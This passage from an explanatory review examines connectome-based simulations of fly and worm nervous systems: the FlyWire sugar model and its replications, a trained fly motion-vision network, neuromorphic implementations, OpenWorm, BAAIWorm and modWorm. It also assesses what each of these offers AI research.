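Another team, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), tested the model more strictly in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* by moving it to a different fly. They kept every parameter but swapped in Bates and colleagues' map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. They set success criteria in advance for 15 known pathways and compared each with a degree-preserving rewired network. Seven pathways passed, including the one through which bitter taste suppresses feeding.

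The sugar test also passed, but barely. MN9 fired at only 1.9 Hz when the sugar neurons fired at 200 Hz, and not at all at 100 Hz, the rate that Shiu and colleagues had used for tuning. Gaps in the new map may be part of the reason, since neurons with missing connections receive less excitation.

Some of the other failures had clear causes. The giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump, reaches a jump motor neuron mostly through gap junctions. In the model, its 13 chemical synapses were too few to fire the motor neuron, so Minnick and colleagues had to add an artificial connection worth at least 104 synapses on each side. They also gave every neuron background input, which let inhibitory effects appear in several steering pathways. But even 2 Hz of background input cut the sugar response to 0.35 Hz, below its pass mark. Adding resting activity will probably require retuning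 the rest of the model.

### Later uses, and attempts to add learning

The model's one free parameter needs different values for different maps. *The cyborg fly* (2026) uses 0.275 mV per synapse for the female brain-and-cord map and 0.18 mV for the male one, the largest values at which the response to sugar remained selective. The parameter therefore partly compensates for differences between reconstructions and isn't simply a property of fly synapses.

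Biologists have found the model useful for choosing experiments. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Sapkal and colleagues used it to identify circuits that stop a walking fly. In *From perception to valence* (2025), Christie, Dadyala and colleagues used it to study why sugar is rewarding. They had already activated neurons in living flies and found that a pair called fox makes flies like whatever they are tasting. In the simulation, sugar activated dopamine neurons that signal reward, and silencing fox almost eliminated that response. Experiments in flies confirmed the predicted route. Stimulating fox activated those dopamine neurons, and blocking fox impaired learning driven by sugar-sensing neurons.

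In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) repeated the simulation with similar synaptic strengths and got at most 17 of 307 reward neurons to respond, compared with roughly 200 in the original. Silencing fox made no difference. Asis suspects that a setting differed between the two simulations, perhaps the minimum number of synapses a connection needs to be included in the model. A simulation that is hard to reproduce can evidently still make a correct prediction, but in this case the experiments on flies deserve more confidence than the simulation.

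Asis mainly wanted to make the model learn. In a real fly, each smell activates a small set of neurons called Kenyon cells. When punishment follows, dopamine weakens the synapses from those cells onto the neurons that make the fly approach. Asis added a rule that weakens these synapses in the same way, and let only them change. After 30 pairings of a smell with simulated punishment, the approach neurons' response to it fell from 11.3 to 0.3 Hz, while their responses to other smells changed little. The model could then learn a second smell 85.5% as strongly as an untrained copy did, while keeping most of what it had learned about the first.

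With the wiring as mapped, almost any smell activated the same neurons. Asis had to reverse the sign of 44 neurons and multiply one set of connections by eight before the model could tell smells apart. Minnick and colleagues met the same problem in the other map, where any smell fired about 68% of Kenyon cells, compared with 5 to 10% in flies. The learning rule had to come from experiments on living flies, and the punishment was an artificial signal sent straight to the dopamine neurons. Asis also dropped every connection with fewer than five synapses. Restoring them reversed the model's result on whether training on a second smell weakens memory of the first more than an equal period without training.

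Other modellers have made the neurons more realistic. In conductance-based versions, a synapse opens channels in the membrane, so its effect depends on the receiving neuron's voltage. *The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons* uses such synapses and gives the giant fibre its own membrane resistance. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026) applies a similar model to vision. These changes address real weaknesses, but each adds parameters that modellers must measure or assume.

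### Running the model on special chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's layout, with many small processors that each hold their own memory and communicate in spikes. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) fitted the whole FlyWire model onto 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. One simulated second of the sugar experiment took 4.4 seconds in ordinary software and 54 milliseconds on the chips, or 12 milliseconds with coarser time steps. Firing rates mostly matched the original, and the team traced the differences to two simplifications they made to fit the hardware.

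The speed depends heavily on the model's unrealistically low activity. Only about 0.3% of its neurons fire during the sugar experiment. When Wang and colleagues made every neuron fire at 40 Hz, the advantage over ordinary software fell from about 80-fold to about 2.4-fold at the same time step. Their memory-saving method also relies on synapses that never change. A fly brain with normal activity and learning would be much harder to simulate on these chips.

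In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) has since run the male fly's entire brain and nerve cord in real time on one reprogrammable chip. Ye also trained a linear readout on the simulated activity, which recognised handwritten digits with 86.9% accuracy. A linear classifier working directly on the pixels usually does at least as well. Without a rewired network for comparison, the score can't show whether the fly's wiring helped.

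### What AI could take from it

The model does well on the question of origin, because the discovery that Ir94e neurons suppress feeding came from simulating a connectome, and the experiment followed. Simulations of this kind can produce new knowledge, but most of it is about flies. Nobody can use the fact that sugar and water excite many of the same neurons in a program, so as it stands that finding fails the first of the five questions.

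Shiu and colleagues suggest that hunger adjusts the sugar neurons, thirst adjusts the water neurons, and both sets of neurons feed a single shared circuit for eating and drinking. This is the closest the study comes to a computational principle. Stated generally, the principle is to scale each signal by the current need for what it represents, then combine the results into one measure of appeal. An engineer could use that, but it is close to a weighted sum, which has been part of artificial neural networks from the start, and earlier experiments on living flies had already shown where hunger and thirst act.

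AI researchers didn't need the fly for the other two candidates either. Christie and colleagues describe the fox neurons as the waist of an hourglass, where many taste inputs converge before the signal spreads out again, but networks with a narrow middle layer are an old idea in machine learning. JO-F neurons excite a target while also exciting cells that inhibit it, which any network with negative weights can do.

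Apart from Ye's digits, the model has produced no results on a task that AI developers care about. The fly's wiring connects sugar to MN9 better than shuffled or rewired networks do, but that is a test of biology. The model's known users are neuroscientists and people who design or program unusual chips. Shiu has since moved to Eon Systems, which has connected a fly brain model to a virtual body. The model's success may well encourage investment in emulation by showing how much a model can do with crude neurons and a good map.

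That would help AI only if later emulations showed something this one can't, such as how a brain sets its weights. This model takes its weights directly from the FlyWire map.

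## The trained model of fly motion vision

A second fly model, from 2024, covers the circuits that flies use to see motion. Its wiring also comes from a connectome, but its builders fixed the connection strengths only in part and fitted the rest with backpropagation, the standard training method of deep learning. The trained networks predicted how dozens of neuron types respond to light, although the training used no recordings of fly neurons. Because the networks perform an ordinary computer vision task, researchers can compare them directly with conventional AI.

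### How a circuit detects motion

A light-sensing cell registers only how bright one spot is. When an edge passes over it, its signal changes in the same way whichever side the edge came from. A circuit has to compare neighbouring points at different times to detect motion.

In 1956, Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed a simple way of doing this, to explain how insects respond to moving patterns. Their detector has two neighbouring inputs, *A* and *B*, each measured relative to the average brightness. It delays the signal from *A* by a short time τ and multiplies it by the current signal from *B*. Then it does the same with *A* and *B* swapped, and subtracts:

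*R*(*t*) = *A*(*t* − τ) × *B*(*t*) − *B*(*t* − τ) × *A*(*t*)

Suppose a bright spot passes *A* and reaches *B* 50 ms later, and the detector's delay is also 50 ms. The delayed signal from *A* arrives just as *B* responds, so the left-hand product is 1 in arbitrary units. The delayed signal from *B* arrives long after *A* has stopped responding, so the right-hand product is 0 and the detector's output is +1. A spot moving the other way gives −1. If both points brighten together, the output is 0.

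If the circuit added the delayed *A* to *B* instead of multiplying them, motion from *A* to *B* would produce one peak of height 2, and motion the other way would produce two peaks of height 1, which have the same average. Clark and Fitzgerald (2024) explain in *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* that no purely linear combination of the inputs can tell the two directions apart on average. A threshold after the addition also solves the problem, since a cell that responds only above 1.5 would detect the single tall peak and ignore the two small ones.

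The detector makes characteristic mistakes. Its average response to moving stripes depends on how many pass per second, not on how fast they move, and the same is true of several animals. If a moving pattern also swaps light for dark at every step, one factor in the product changes sign and the detector signals motion in the wrong direction. Humans, macaques and flies all experience this error, called the reverse-phi illusion. Engineers can avoid some of these errors by dividing the change in brightness over time by the change over space, which gives the true speed when the image is clean. But Clark and Fitzgerald note that this estimate is less accurate when the image is noisy, and that multiplying neighbouring signals is the best method when noise is high.

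In flies, T4 and T5 cells are the first neurons to prefer one direction of motion. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones. Both come in four subtypes, one each for upward, downward, forward and backward motion. Biologists established this by recording from living flies, so modellers can check their predictions against known answers.

### Building the network from repeated columns

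The fly's eye has roughly 700 to 900 facets, and the neurons behind each facet form a column that repeats across the eye with little change. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used this regularity in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* to build a large network from partial reconstructions containing 1,801 neurons. They combined the reconstructions into an average wiring pattern and repeated it across 721 columns. The network has 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. It leaves out most of the more than 200 cell types in the fly's optic lobe, the part of the brain behind each eye.

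According to the supplement to *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, the reconstruction had missed much of the lopsided layout of one important input to T5, so the team substituted a layout based on published anatomy. That was reasonable, but it means that a feature motion detectors need came from the published anatomy rather than the original reconstruction.

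Many neurons in this part of the fly brain don't spike, so the model neurons don't either. Each has a voltage *V* that changes smoothly:

τ × d*V*/d*t* = −*V* + *V*rest + *e* + the sum of its synaptic inputs

Here τ is a time constant that sets how quickly the neuron responds, *V*rest is its resting voltage, and *e* is the light signal, which only the photoreceptors receive. Each synaptic input is

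α × (+1 or −1) × *N* × max(0, *V*sender).

*N*, the number of synapses, comes from the connectome. The sign comes mostly from data on which transmitters and receptors each cell type makes. A sending neuron has no effect while its voltage is below zero, and this threshold provides the nonlinearity that motion detection requires. The remaining factor, α, is the strength of one synapse. It is the same for every connection between a given pair of cell types, so ten synapses from an Mi1 cell onto a T4 cell are twice as strong as five. Training sets α, τ and *V*rest.

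Sharing these values greatly reduces the number of free parameters. Lappalainen and colleagues work through the count:

| Assumption added | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| Any neuron may connect to any other | 2.2 billion |
| One wiring pattern repeats across the eye, and cells of a type share their properties | 3.0 million |
| Connections reach no further than five columns | 385,000 |
| Only the 604 pairs of cell types joined in the connectome may connect | 55,000 |
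| Strengths within each pair follow synapse counts | 734 |

The final 734 parameters are 604 synapse strengths, 65 time constants and 65 resting voltages. There are 65 because the team modelled two parts of one very large neuron, CT1, as separate types. Repeating one pattern across the eye gives the largest single reduction in parameters, a factor of about 720. Convolutional networks reduce parameters in the same way, and the repetition is close to real in the fly's eye, unlike in the cat's visual cortex.

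### Training on an animated film

The team trained the network to estimate optic flow, the speed and direction of movement at every point in a moving image. They used 23 sequences from Sintel, a computer-animated film that vision researchers use as a benchmark because the true motion of every pixel is known. They converted the frames to greyscale, reduced each one to 721 points of light and fed them to the simulated photoreceptors in clips of about 0.8 seconds.

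A small additional network, the decoder, turned the activity of 34 cell types into an estimate of the flow. It received activity from only one instant at a time, so it had to rely on comparisons made in the fly circuit to detect motion. After each batch of clips, backpropagation through the decoder and every time step of the simulation calculated how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. The program then adjusted all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeated these steps for about 250,000 rounds.

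The decoder has another 7,427 trained parameters, according to *FlyHack*, a set of stress tests of the model (Dhawan, 2026). The figure of 734 is therefore right for the fly circuit but leaves out about nine-tenths of the trained parameters.

Training is used here to find plausible values for properties of the circuit that nobody has measured, not to model how a fly learns, since a real fly never sees the correct answers for a film. The method assumes that evolution has made the circuit good at detecting motion. That assumption is safe for T4 and T5 because biologists already knew that these cells detect motion. For a circuit whose function is unknown, a modeller wouldn't know what task to train it on.

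### What the trained networks predicted

Lappalainen and colleagues repeated the training to get 50 networks with the same wiring but different fitted parameters. They flashed simulated light at each one and checked whether each cell type responded more to brightening or to darkening. Experimenters had established this preference for 32 cell types. The median prediction of the 50 networks was right for all 32, and the network with the lowest task error was right for 30.

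This score is impressive, but training the circuit contributed little to it. When the team gave the circuit random parameters and trained only the decoder, predictions of light and dark preference were still accurate. This makes sense because the preference depends largely on the signs of the connections. Photoreceptors inhibit the cells that follow them, so those cells prefer darkness, and a cell that those cells inhibit prefers light.

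Predicting responses to motion was a harder test. The ten networks with the lowest task error correctly predicted that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges, that T5 cells respond to moving dark edges, and that the cells that give them input have no preferred direction. These results were not obvious from the local wiring, because 19 cell types have the asymmetric input that direction selectivity requires, but only 12 of them were direction-selective in the networks.

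The networks also developed a mechanism that experimenters had found in flies. A T4 cell gets fast excitation from cells that respond to the centre of its patch of the visual field and slower inhibition from Mi4 cells that respond to one side of it. When an edge comes from the side opposite the Mi4 input, the excitation arrives first and the T4 cell responds. When the edge comes from the Mi4 side, the inhibition has built up in time to cancel the excitation. The circuit compares neighbouring points across a delay, as Hassenstein and Reichardt proposed, but it suppresses the response to the wrong direction instead of multiplying signals to boost the response to the right one.

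Lappalainen and colleagues compared the networks with 26 earlier studies and found that they agreed almost everywhere. One exception was a cell type called Tm4, whose predicted response to light flashes in the best networks was the opposite of the real cells' response. Nearly all of these checks used results that had already been published. The most interesting new prediction is that a cell type called TmY3 detects motion independently of T4 and T5. Nobody had recorded from TmY3 when the paper came out, and its predicted preferred direction varied between networks.

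### Different solutions to the same task

The 50 networks did not all work in the same way. Lappalainen and colleagues grouped them by how T4c, the subtype that prefers upward motion in real flies, responded to film clips. There were three clusters:

| T4c in this cluster | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| Has no preferred direction | 5.357 |

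The networks in which T4c preferred downward instead of upward motion were less than half a percent worse at the task. In these networks, the roles of two other cell types were swapped, so that Mi4 preferred darkness and Mi9 preferred light, the reverse of the real fly. The decoder can compensate by treating T4c activity as a sign of downward motion.

Across the 50 networks, those with lower task error tended to have more realistic direction selectivity, with a correlation of 0.60. The team therefore suggested using task error to pick the networks most likely to be right. This method doesn't seem reliable. *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* reports that when such networks were retrained under nominally identical conditions, task performance stayed similar, but the clusters with the lowest error did not consistently match the real neurons.

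Dhawan also checked the preferred directions of all eight T4 and T5 subtypes in each of the 50 released networks. Only 190 of the 400 were within 45 degrees of the direction found in flies, compared with about 100 expected from random guessing. Even in the ten networks ranked best, the figure was 51 of 80. Silencing T4 and T5 ruined most networks' ability to report the direction of moving stripes, but two of the 50 could still do it nearly as well as before, presumably using other cells. A single trained network is therefore a poor guide to any particular neuron, though this doesn't contradict the original results, which mostly concern medians and the best networks. When another team wanted a network with the correct direction in every T4 and T5 subtype, they combined parameters from two released ones.

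### Which measurements mattered

To find out what the predictions depended on, Lappalainen and colleagues trained further sets of 50 networks with parts of the connectome withheld. The networks predicted light and dark preferences correctly as long as the signs were known. Predicting direction selectivity in T4 and T5 required data on which individual cells connect, but not synapse counts. Without the counts, though, the networks couldn't predict which direction each subtype prefers. Networks that were given only the connections between cell types, and had to learn everything else, predicted neural activity poorly.

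Training was just as necessary, since networks with the full connectome but random parameters predicted direction selectivity badly. Merging all the excitatory cells into one type and all the inhibitory cells into another made predictions about as bad as random parameters did. But merging the four T4 subtypes into one type, and the four T5 subtypes into another, did no harm, because their wiring already distinguishes them.

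These experiments show that the connectome helps predict what the fly's neurons do, but not that it makes the network better at detecting motion. Dhiman compared fly and rewired wiring in this same network and found no advantage for the fly's, though the comparison covered only the first ten steps of training. Liu's warning about borrowed parameters also applies to this network. A mirror image of the fly's wiring should detect motion about as well as the original, and Liu constructed parameters with which it nearly did. But when the mirrored wiring was given parameters trained on the real wiring, it did worse than a scrambled version in all 50 networks.

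### When wiring determines activity

Wiring predicted much more here than it did in Randi and colleagues' worms. Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that sparse connections were part of the reason, since training has fewer ways to solve a task when there are fewer connections. They tested this on artificial networks, where they could know the right answer.

The team used artificial networks in place of the animal. They trained networks with six hidden layers, usually of 128 neurons each, to recognise handwritten digits, and pruned them until only a chosen share of the possible connections remained. They then made a copy of each network with the same connections and signs but random strengths, trained it on the same digits, and compared the activity of matching neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections were present and 0.38 when 80% were. When the team also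 gave the copies rough measurements of the connection strengths, each off by up to 50%, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the wiring was.

The fly network is at the sparse end of this range. Only about 14% of the possible pairs of cell types connect, and synapse counts give a rough idea of the connections' relative strength. But the digit experiment was easier than the real problem. Signals in those networks flowed in one direction only, while the fly circuit is full of loops. The copies also used exactly the right neuron equations and training task, both of which modellers have to guess for a real brain.

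*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, by Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2025), presents a theory of networks with loops. According to Dhawan's summary, connectivity alone is often not enough to determine the activity of such networks, but recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can determine it.

A few recordings can help so much because they can distinguish networks that produce the same output. Suppose neuron A passes a signal to an output neuron. Doubling the strength of A's inputs and its resting voltage, while halving the strength of its connection to the output, makes A twice as active but leaves the output unchanged. No amount of training on the output can distinguish the two versions, but one recording from A can. In a real circuit, the recording also limits how the neurons connected to A can behave.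 For example, keeping only the networks in which T4c prefers upward motion, as it does in flies, was enough to get Mi4 and Mi9 right as well.

How many recordings a modeller needs will depend on how many different solutions the circuit's wiring allows. Thousands of recordings were not enough for the worm, which is a reason not to be too optimistic. If the equations leave out a mechanism such as peptide signalling, no choice of parameters can make up for it. Fly motion vision is close to the best case because the wiring repeats, the cell types are well defined, the signs of most connections are known, and the circuit has an obvious function.

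### Predictions from wiring alone, and from behaviour

Some visual cells have wiring so regular that a researcher can predict their function without simulating anything. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, did this for Dm3 cells, whose activity nobody had recorded. Their strongest input comes from Tm1 cells, each of which responds to about one facet of the eye. Seung mapped the Tm1 inputs to each of some 1,270 Dm3 cells and found that they usually form a short line, about four times as long as it is wide. The lines run in three directions, one for each type of Dm3 cell. Seung therefore predicts that each type responds to edges or bars at its own angle.

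Dm3 cells also connect mainly to cells that prefer other angles, which they probably inhibit. Neuroscientists proposed the same arrangement for the mammalian visual cortex more than 50 years ago, as a way to sharpen a cell's preference for one angle. If the prediction is right, flies and mammals see shapes in similar ways. That would be a good discovery about flies, but AI developers wouldn't gain much from it, because image-recognition networks routinely learn edge detectors by themselves.

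The prediction still needs to be tested by recording from a fly. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* reports that cells in a spiking simulation form orderly maps of preferred angle. This is weak confirmation, because a simulation of fly wiring inherits whatever is in that wiring. The general approach has better support. A late 2025 preprint listed by Janelia, a research institute in Virginia, uses the male fly connectome to trace signals from the photoreceptors into the central brain. It predicts what thousands of unrecorded cell types respond to, and its predictions are consistent with existing recordings.

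In *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, Cowley and colleagues (2024) trained a deep network to predict a male fly's behaviour during courtship from what he sees of the female. They used data from males in which they had silenced one type of visual neuron at a time, so they did not need a connectome. When training on data from flies with a given cell type silenced, they switched off the corresponding unit in the network, which pushed that unit to take on the role of the silenced cells. Results from the trained model suggested that many cell types work together to guide courtship, whereas earlier work had tended to assign each type its own behaviour.

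Seung's method needed the wiring and earlier recordings from Tm1, while Lappalainen and colleagues needed the wiring and a task, and Cowley and colleagues needed many behavioural experiments. Seung's method takes the least work, but it gets harder with each step away from the eye because signals from more routes mix. Training can handle the mixing if the modeller knows what the circuit is for. Toyoda (2025), in *Connectome Constrained Unsupervised Learning*, tries to relax that condition by training an optic lobe model as an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, so it doesn't need correct answers about motion.

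### How it compares with ordinary computer vision

As a system for estimating optic flow, the fly network is poor. Dhawan trained ordinary convolutional networks on the same film, reduced to the same 721 points, and compared their errors with those of the ten highest-ranked fly networks:

| Network | Trained parameters | Average error | Improvement on predicting no motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly networks | 8,161 | 1,132.7 | 6% |
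| Small convolutional network | 8,161 | 1,098.7 | 9% |
| Medium convolutional network | 50,002 | 1,040.6 | 14% |
| Large convolutional network | 988,418 | 1,028.8 | 15% |

The known biases in the comparison mostly favour the fly networks. They had trained for 250,000 steps, against 30,000 for the others, and had probably seen some of the test clips during training. Lappalainen and colleagues never claimed otherwise, and they trained ordinary networks of their own to estimate how low the error could go.

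The fly network looks better on efficiency. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks could tell if an approaching object would hit the viewer. They took networks already trained on optic flow, froze them, and trained only a readout for the new task. The fly network needed 0.186 billion arithmetic operations per estimate. RAFT, a well-known optic-flow system, needed up to 27,402 billion but was not proportionally better at coping with flicker, fog and other disturbances.

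Much of that gap arises because RAFT received images with 240 times as many points. Garcia-Duran and colleagues also included a more informative control, which kept the fly network's equations and number of connections but not its exact wiring. It used slightly less computing than the fly network, estimated optic flow slightly better and withstood most of the disturbances at least as well. The efficiency therefore seems to come from sparse connections and a small input, and engineers can use both without a connectome. There is no sign yet that the fly's exact wiring helps. The experiment may have missed a benefit, though, because the control had about 1.5 million trainable parameters to the fly network's 734, and the team tested only one network of each kind.

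The same study links the network's weaknesses to the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector of 1956. Garcia-Duran and colleagues painted the approaching object with textures designed to make the network miss a collision, and found that these textures reversed the detector's signal between neighbouring points, as the reverse-phi illusion does. They then designed textures to reverse that signal without using the network. These lowered the network's estimated chance of a collision to about 0.3, although the object was on course to hit.

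This explanation of how the network fails could suggest new illusions to try on real flies. But the failure isn't peculiar to fly wiring, since Dhawan's convolutional networks were also fooled by versions of reverse-phi. Neither they nor the fly networks reproduced another illusion, in which flies turn in response to a stationary pattern of brightness gradients. A network trained to detect motion probably comes to rely on correlations between neighbouring points whatever its wiring, so AI researchers didn't need a model of the fly to find them.

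### Reuse, and the direction of borrowing

The trained networks are free to download. *The (Butter)fly Dream* (2026) keeps all 50 fixed and feeds them video from world models, which are AI systems that generate what a scene will look like next. Most other uses are studies of the fly or of the model itself. No published work appears to put the networks into a working robot or a commercial vision system, and their accuracy gives engineers little reason to try.

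Other researchers have borrowed the general plan of fly vision instead of the network. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) describes FlyVision, an image classifier with parallel light and dark pathways followed by recurrent stages in which groups of units interact. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photograph, its large version got 66.25% right with 3.7 million parameters. ResNet18, an ordinary network from 2015, got 69.25% right with 11.7 million. FlyVision is smaller but needs about four times as many arithmetic operations per image, which is usually a bad trade. On chest X-rays, it scored 92.8% to ResNet18's 91.6%. The two networks differ in so many ways that neither result can be attributed to the features borrowed from the fly.

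The model may be more useful to AI as a way to test methods for analyzing networks. Researchers who study artificial networks use shortcuts to estimate which connections matter, because removing connections one at a time from a large network takes too long. The fly network has only 604 types of connection, so Dhawan could test every one and compare the shortcuts' estimates with the true effects. When Dhawan replaced a connection's signal with its average, one method's estimates had a correlation of 0.13 with the true effects, because the method estimated the effect of deleting the signal instead. Adapting the method to the replacement raised the correlation to 0.87. This is useful, but language-model researchers had already found that such results depend on how one removes a component, and a small artificial network would have worked as well for the test.

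Most of the borrowing has been by fly researchers from AI. Lappalainen and colleagues took the training algorithm, the software, the film benchmark and the convolutional treatment of the eye from machine learning. Garcia-Duran and colleagues tested the fly network with attacks developed against image classifiers. *Graph Neural Networks Recover Interpretable Circuit Models from Neural Activity* uses another AI method to infer the fly model's wiring from its simulated activity, in the hope that the same method will work on recordings from real brains.

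The use of backpropagation also limits what AI developers could learn from the model about how learning works. Evolution, development and perhaps experience set the strengths of the synapses in a real fly's visual system, and nobody knows the rules in detail. In the model, backpropagation sets those strengths, and AI developers already had that algorithm.

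## Worm models from OpenWorm to BAAIWorm

Nobody has emulated the worm, although it has about 460 times fewer neurons than the fly brain in FlyWire and biologists mapped them decades earlier. Several teams have built simulated worms that crawl, but crawling is weak evidence that the simulated neurons work like real ones, because a modeller can get a worm-shaped body to crawl in many ways.

### Why a mapped worm is hard to simulate

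In most worm neurons, voltage rises and falls smoothly instead of spiking, and the cell releases more or less transmitter as the voltage changes. Shiu and colleagues could give every fly neuron the same firing threshold and still make useful predictions, but a worm model depends more on how each cell's voltage responds to input. To measure this directly, an experimenter has to cut through an immobilized worm's tough outer layer and hold an electrode against one cell. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the electrical properties of large parts of the worm's nervous system are still only partly known.

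Calcium imaging records many more cells but is slow. One of the larger datasets has about 1,000 minutes of recordings from some 60 freely moving worms, covering roughly 150 head neurons at 1.7 images per second. No dataset yet covers 90% of the neurons in the whole body.

The worm's wiring is also less settled than people often assume. The 1986 map combined sections from five animals, one of them a larva and another a male. Later maps of individual worms show that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same sex and age. Some of these differences may not matter, but nobody knows which. Worms also learn, sometimes within a minute. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* points out that a map averaged over many trials can't explain behaviour that changes this quickly.

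Earlier projects ran into the same gaps. OpenWorm's history of the field describes a team at Hiroshima University that, around 2004, simulated a worm backing away from a poke on the head. The team didn't know the connection strengths, so they used a machine learning algorithm to choose them. A 2011 review on the forum LessWrong, *Whole Brain Emulation*, found that no worm simulation had got very far and that all relied on guesswork or automated search to fill in some parts. A follow-up post was titled *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*.

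### OpenWorm

OpenWorm, a volunteer project started in 2011, aims to build a virtual worm from the bottom up. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes a modular design that lets contributors replace one part without rebuilding the rest. The two main parts are c302, which simulates the neurons, and Sibernetic, which simulates the body.

The c302 software reads a connectome and generates a simulation of it at a chosen level of detail. The simplest versions use integrate-and-fire neurons, and the most detailed divide each neuron into compartments with their own ion channels, the pores through which current enters and leaves a cell. In the version that runs with the body today, all 302 neurons are identical, with four kinds of channel whose properties come from studies of muscle. The synapses have the same baseline strength.

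Sibernetic represents the worm and the liquid or gel around it as about 100,000 particles that push on their neighbours. Activity in the simulated neurons raises calcium in 95 muscle cells, and the calcium sets how hard each one pulls. The body then bends and pushes against its surroundings. In a project roadmap, OpenWorm (2026) puts the simulated worm's speed, curvature and wave frequency within 15% of those of real worms.

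That frequency figure needs some caution. The standard demonstration lasts 15 milliseconds, but a crawling worm takes more than a second to complete one wave, so the figure must come from longer runs. OpenWorm has published a movie of five simulated seconds, but its current video software runs out of memory after about two, and its tool for comparing movement with real worms is broken. Signals travel only from the neurons to the muscles, so the simulated worm can't feel a touch, smell food or sense that its body has bent.

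Completing the roadmap would fix much of this. It schedules 128 distinct classes of neuron for September 2026, touch and neuropeptides for December 2026, and three working organ systems for June 2027. The eventual goal is a simulated worm with all 959 of its non-reproductive cells. But these steps depend on an earlier phase of basic software repairs, which the roadmap still lists as "Proposed" despite a target of June 2026. OpenWorm estimates that this phase needs only about 133 hours of work, but no part of it has a named owner.

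Progress on simulating the worm has been slow partly because of a shortage of people and money, which a determined funder could fix. OpenWorm's best-known fundraising campaign brought in $121,000, and no laboratory has all the necessary expertise. The delay is therefore weaker evidence that the biology makes emulation difficult than 15 years of failure at a well-funded institute would be.

### BAAIWorm

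BAAIWorm, published in December 2024 and named after the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is the most detailed simulated worm so far. It reuses OpenWorm's cell shapes, synapse models and three-dimensional body, and adds feedback from the environment to the neurons, which OpenWorm lacked.

The BAAIWorm team began by modelling individual neurons as branching trees of compartments, each less than 2 micrometres long, and used 14 types of ion channel. They adjusted the channels in five representative neurons until the simulated currents matched electrode recordings, then grouped the remaining neurons by function and gave them parameters based on these five. *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, from the National Biomedical Imaging Center, describes the result as a simulation of all 302 neurons, but the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* counts 136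 and lists the full network as future work.

Next they connected the cells with synapses and gap junctions placed along the branches. They fitted the strengths of these connections to calcium recordings. For each pair of neurons, they calculated how closely the two cells' activity rose and fell together in the worm, on a scale from −1 to 1, and did the same in the model. The error to reduce was

the average, over all pairs, of (correlation in the model − correlation in the worm)².

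The optimiser adjusted the strengths in small steps, reducing this error to 0.076. A typical pair was therefore off by about 0.28 (the square root of 0.076), which is a fair match but not a close one.

Even a perfect match between the model's correlations and the worm's would not show which neurons drive which, because the same correlation can arise when either neuron drives the other or when a third cell drives both. The team also didn't hold the optimiser strictly to each neuron's known transmitter, so a connection that excites its target in the worm could inhibit it in the model, as long as the overall pattern of correlations matched.

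The body consists of 3,341 tetrahedra and 96 muscles, with the muscles arranged in four rows of 24. A real worm has 95 muscles, but an even number is easier to model. The team calculated the thrust and drag on the body's surface instead of simulating the surrounding liquid in full, which made the simulation fast enough to run at 30 frames per second.

The simulation runs in a loop. The food concentration at the worm's position drives its sensory neurons, the signal spreads through the network to the muscles, and the body moves. The concentration at the new position is slightly different, which changes the input to the neurons. The simulated worm zigzags towards the food in this way, roughly as real worms do.

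The team then removed the neurons' branches, the synapses or the gap junctions, and each removal disrupted activity across the network and impaired forward movement. This shows that the simulated neurons contribute to the movement and that the body would not have crawled just as well without them. It is much weaker evidence that the particular connections are right, because the optimiser had tuned the connection strengths with every part present, and most tuned networks will fail if they lose a whole class of connections. A better test would be to rewire the network, refit it the same way, and see whether the simulated worm could still reach the food.

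### modWorm and other recent models

Kim, Florman and colleagues (2025), in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics*, took nearly the opposite approach with a model called modWorm. They used simpler neurons but included all 279 outside the pharynx that have synapses, and in the basic version they fitted no parameters to the worm's behaviour. In outline, the voltage *V* of each neuron follows

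*C* × d*V*/d*t* = −*G* × (*V* − *V*rest) + gap-junction current + synaptic current + injected current.

Here *C* sets how much current it takes to change the voltage, and *G* how quickly charge leaks away. A neighbour with voltage *V*j contributes

- through gap junctions: *N* × *g*gap × (*V*j − *V*)
- through chemical synapses: *N* × *g*syn × *s*j × (*E*j − *V*)

*N* is the number of contacts in the connectome. Gap junctions pull the voltages of two neurons together. A chemical synapse pulls the receiving neuron towards a fixed voltage *E*j, which is high for excitatory transmitters and low for inhibitory ones. The pull gets stronger as the sender's voltage rises, because this increases *s*j. The two conductances, *g*gap and *g*syn, are the same throughout the network. Kim and colleagues assumed that acetylcholine and glutamate excite and that GABA inhibits, which is wrong for at least some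 worm neurons, including OLL, described earlier.

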